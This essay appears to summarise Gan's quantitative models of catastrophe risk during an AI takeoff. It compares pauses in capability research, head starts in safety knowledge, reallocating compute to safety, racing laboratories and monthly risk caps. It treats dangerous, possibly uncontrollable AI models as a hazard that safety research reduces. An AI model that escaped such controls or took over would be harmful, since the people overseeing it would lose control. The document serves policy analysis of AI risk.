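Suppose researchers gain an extra month's worth of safety knowledge while capability research carries on as planned. This is a one-month head start, since at every later moment K is as large as it would otherwise have been a month afterwards. All later hazard shrinks by a fraction of about m, which saves

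mA.

Now suppose the laboratory instead pauses capability research for a month and then resumes the same path. It reaches each later capability level with the same extra m of knowledge, but it has spent a month exposed to its current model. Gan shows that this saves

mA − w.

The head start cuts risk by exactly w more than the pause does. At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.0861, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so the head start cuts risk by 0.119 and the pause by 0.117. The first model is nearly harmless, so waiting with it adds almost no risk.

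The calculation for longer pauses must account for safety work making the paused model safer. Exposure during a 12-month pause therefore equals only 7.5 months at the initial hazard. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, and a 12-month head start lowers it to 38.9%. An 11.6-month head start would lower the risk as much as the 12-month pause.

The difference grows quickly as the models become more dangerous. The table uses Gan's formulas to compare a one-year pause starting at various points in the takeoff with an equal gain in safety knowledge at the same point without a pause.

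| Month of the takeoff | Hazard of standing still, per month | Risk with a one-year pause | Risk with a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 40.0% | 38.9% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 42.8% | 40.6% |
| 12 | 1.8% | 51.7% | 44.8% |
| 15 | 5.1% | 66.6% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 8.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| 17 | 18.3% | 90.2% | 61.7% |

From month 15.9, a pause with safety research at its usual share increases risk. A year's pause in month 17 raises the risk from 75% to 90%, because the laboratory's model already has a hazard of about 18% a month when the pause begins. Head starts also lose value over time, but only because less of the danger remains for the new knowledge to reduce. If all the danger were step risk, w would be zero and the last two columns would be equal in every row.

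Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, which may understate the value of late safety work. If the final models remain dangerous for years, what researchers learn in month 17 protects people for all of that time. Gan also tried a version in which state risk continues after the takeoff and declines only as safety knowledge grows. A cap on monthly risk, which mostly slows the last stretch, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10.5 points in the main scenario and by 52.3 points in this version.

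### What a paused laboratory does with its chips

A pause in capability research frees half of the laboratory's compute, and how the laboratory uses that compute matters more than the exposure, at least early on. Gan compares three uses.

| Use of compute during the pause | Hazard saved by a month's pause at the start | Pausing stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.057 | month 14.8 |
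| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 0.117 | month 15.9 |
| Research compute moves to safety | 0.255 | month 16.7 |

Safety knowledge still grows when all the freed research compute goes to customers, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and comes from sources such as watching models in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Moving the research compute to safety therefore multiplies safety's share by eleven but makes safety knowledge grow only 2.16 times as fast. The pause is still worth more than four times as much as one in which the chips go to customers. The latest useful starting date moves by less than two months, because exposure rises steeply at the end.

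These results favour early pauses, but there is a good argument for waiting, because stronger models may make safety research more productive. Gan credits Bostrom (2026) with a multi-phase model in which a later pause can be worth more for this reason. Knowledge gained on weak models may also lose its value on strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which research compute goes to safety.

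| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is about three points. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start under those conditions is month 26, and waiting gains about six points. Starting late is risky, however, because a government aiming for the best month has to know how far the takeoff has got, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18-month version. Pausing several months too late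 could lose far more than the three points lost by pausing nine months too early.

Some people also expect safety productivity to rise far more than threefold over the takeoff. The case for late pauses in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, rests on billions of AI researchers who could do in years what people could not do in decades. If safety productivity rose a hundredfold, Gan's comparison could favour a much later start, though it would still include the risk of keeping those AI researchers running.

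### When safety research achieves nothing

If researchers learn nothing during a delay, mA is zero and only the exposure is left. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2026 paper Gan draws on, distinguish risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. They show that faster technological development can lower total risk when stagnation is risky.

In Gan's examples, a slowdown can raise risk when danger builds up over time. One rule cuts the capability research share from 50% to 7.7%, raises the safety share to 25%, and makes the takeoff a year longer. If safety research is useless, the risk rises from 75% to 80.4% under this rule, and to 91.8% under a rule that forces companies to do their research with old models. The AI Futures Project likes such a lag because it gains more time at high levels of capability, but each month is most dangerous at those levels.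 The lag therefore depends on productive safety research more than other policies do.

An early pause lowers the risk even when safety research is useless. Pausing for 12 months at the start adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard while the laboratory waits. Its stock of chips keeps growing, so it later passes through the more dangerous levels faster, which removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. This rebound makes a pause delay dangerous AI by less than the pause's own length, but here it is an advantage. From month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster progress removes.

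This result assumes that step risk is proportional to speed, so that crossing a level twice as fast is no more dangerous in total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that hazard might rise more than proportionally with speed, in which case a sudden catch-up would add risk. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project have the same worry about chips that accumulate during a pause. Given these concerns, I would not rely on the 4.7 points.

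### Pausing compared with a larger safety share

A laboratory can gain safety knowledge without delaying the takeoff by taking compute from its customers. This is the closest the model comes to a head start, and it adds no exposure to danger. The table compares it with several policies that delay the takeoff by up to a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, gives the figure for slower research alone, and the other figures come from Gan's comparison of rules.

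| Policy | Longest delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | 75.0% |
| Safety share raised from 5% to 25%, from customers | none | 45.9% |
| Capability research cut from 50% to 7.7% | 12 months | 47% |
| Both of these changes | 12 months | 16.4% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moves to safety | 12 months | 20.2% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 12 months | 62.7% |

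Multiplying the safety share by five has nearly the same effect here as a year's slowdown. By the end of the takeoff, K reaches 1.55 with neither policy, 2.5 with the larger share, and 2.6 with the slowdown, but the slowdown's extra months of exposure cancel that small advantage. Together the two policies bring K to 4.2, because one raises the rate of learning and the other lengthens the time over which it runs. Since rate and time multiply, a government that has already adopted one policy gains more from the other, whereas in a deadline model a year of delay and a year of head start add.

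The ranking changes if safety research is less productive than Gan assumed. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the larger safety share lowers the risk by only 7.4 points, while the pause that moves research compute to safety lowers it by 20.8 points.

A companion paper by Gan considers a laboratory that already spends 14.8% of its compute on safety and adds one percentage point. Taking that point from customers cuts cumulative hazard by 0.033 and leaves every capability date unchanged. Taking it from capability research cuts hazard by 0.041, because it adds the same safety work and also delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay accounts for the extra 0.008, since the additional learning time lowers hazard by 0.010 and the added exposure raises it by 0.002. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the same delay would lower hazard by 0.006 through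 learning and raise it by 0.009 through exposure, so taking the point from customers would be better. The delay stops helping when productivity falls below 16.3% of the fitted value.

Customers lose something under either option. Taking their compute for safety work leaves them less to use now, and slowing research means they get better models later. Gan limits the loss to 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the takeoff. Which option cuts more hazard then depends on whether customers can use the chips freed when capability research ends. If they can use all of those chips at once, a delay deprives them of a lot, and safety work done with their compute cuts a third more hazard per unit of lost services than slowing research does. If they can use none, slowing research cuts about a third more.

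At this budget, taking compute only from customers, and most of it early, leaves the 51% risk mentioned earlier. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers that by less than one percentage point, even when customers could not use the freed chips. With a budget six times as large, customers have so little compute left that taking more hurts them badly. Slowing research as well then lowers the risk from 30.0% to 21.1%, even if customers could use every freed chip.

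Real laboratories may already be closer to the second case. In Gan's model, slowing research is the better way to free compute for safety whenever research takes more than 64% of the total. Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be above or below 64%.

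### How racing laboratories respond

The laboratory so far has followed set rules, but in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories choose their own speed as they race for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, so each takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds but gets the whole benefit of arriving early. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that each laboratory puts 50% of its compute into capability research and finishes in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe.

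If the three laboratories chose one common speed to maximise their total payoff, they would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. This assumes safety research is as productive as Gan's fit implies. With no learning, another month of delay would add hazard at every speed, and the laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

A common rule can last that long only if no outside rival catches up. If the rule may delay the finish by at most a year, the best common speed leaves a risk of 47%, as in the table above. A compulsory 25% safety share with no speed limit reduces risk less than the table suggests. As safety knowledge makes each advance less dangerous, the laboratories have less reason to hold back, so they raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6% instead of 45.9%.

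Higher safety productivity has a similar side effect, because racing laboratories respond by going faster, which cancels 26 to 34% of the gain. This policy therefore also moves both dates. The response reduces the benefit of a head start more than that of a delay, because a binding speed limit leaves laboratories no room to speed up. The direction of this effect seems more trustworthy than its size, because the size depends on a contest that Gan fitted to an assumed 50% research share, and the model gives laboratories no income from customers before the race ends.

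### Learning first, then catching up

The AI Futures Project proposes a cap on each company's risk, for example 1% a month. Governments that fear a foreign rival also want to limit the delay. Gan asks whether a government can promise both limits, using a cap of 4.9% a month for three companies together and a maximum delay of 12 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model in the takeoff would have a state risk of 2.82 a month. This is a rate, so it can exceed one. At that rate, a catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average. The risk is 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 months. The takeoff can last 30 months, its usual 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan's fitted value, it is impossible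 to keep both promises.

Under one policy that comes close to that limit, the laboratory spends all its compute on safety for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path exactly a year late. As in the year-long halt described earlier, compute has grown enough by then that this path takes one eighth of the laboratory's compute instead of one half, so the other seven eighths can go to safety for the remaining 18 months. Gan calls the general rule the replay identity. If compute grows at a rate G and the laboratory waits τ months, it can do the same amount of research with its original research share multiplied by e^(−Gτ).

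This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the fitted value. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8% at exactly 69% and 2% at the fitted value. At the fitted value, a laboratory that kept its original dates and gave safety all the compute its customers use would face a risk of about 29%. It could not raise safety's share of compute above one half without slowing down, whereas delay frees more compute for safety.

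The drawback is that customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of five years' worth of services. If a government could be sure that productivity is at least the fitted value, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. The laboratory would then split its compute between research (21%), safety (40%) and customers (39%) during the replay. Customers would lose 4.1% of their services, and the risk would be 8%.

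This result depends on whether lessons from a year spent with the weakest model still hold for the strongest. If half of that knowledge doesn't carry over, safety research must be 7% more productive than the fitted value for the policy to stay within the cap.
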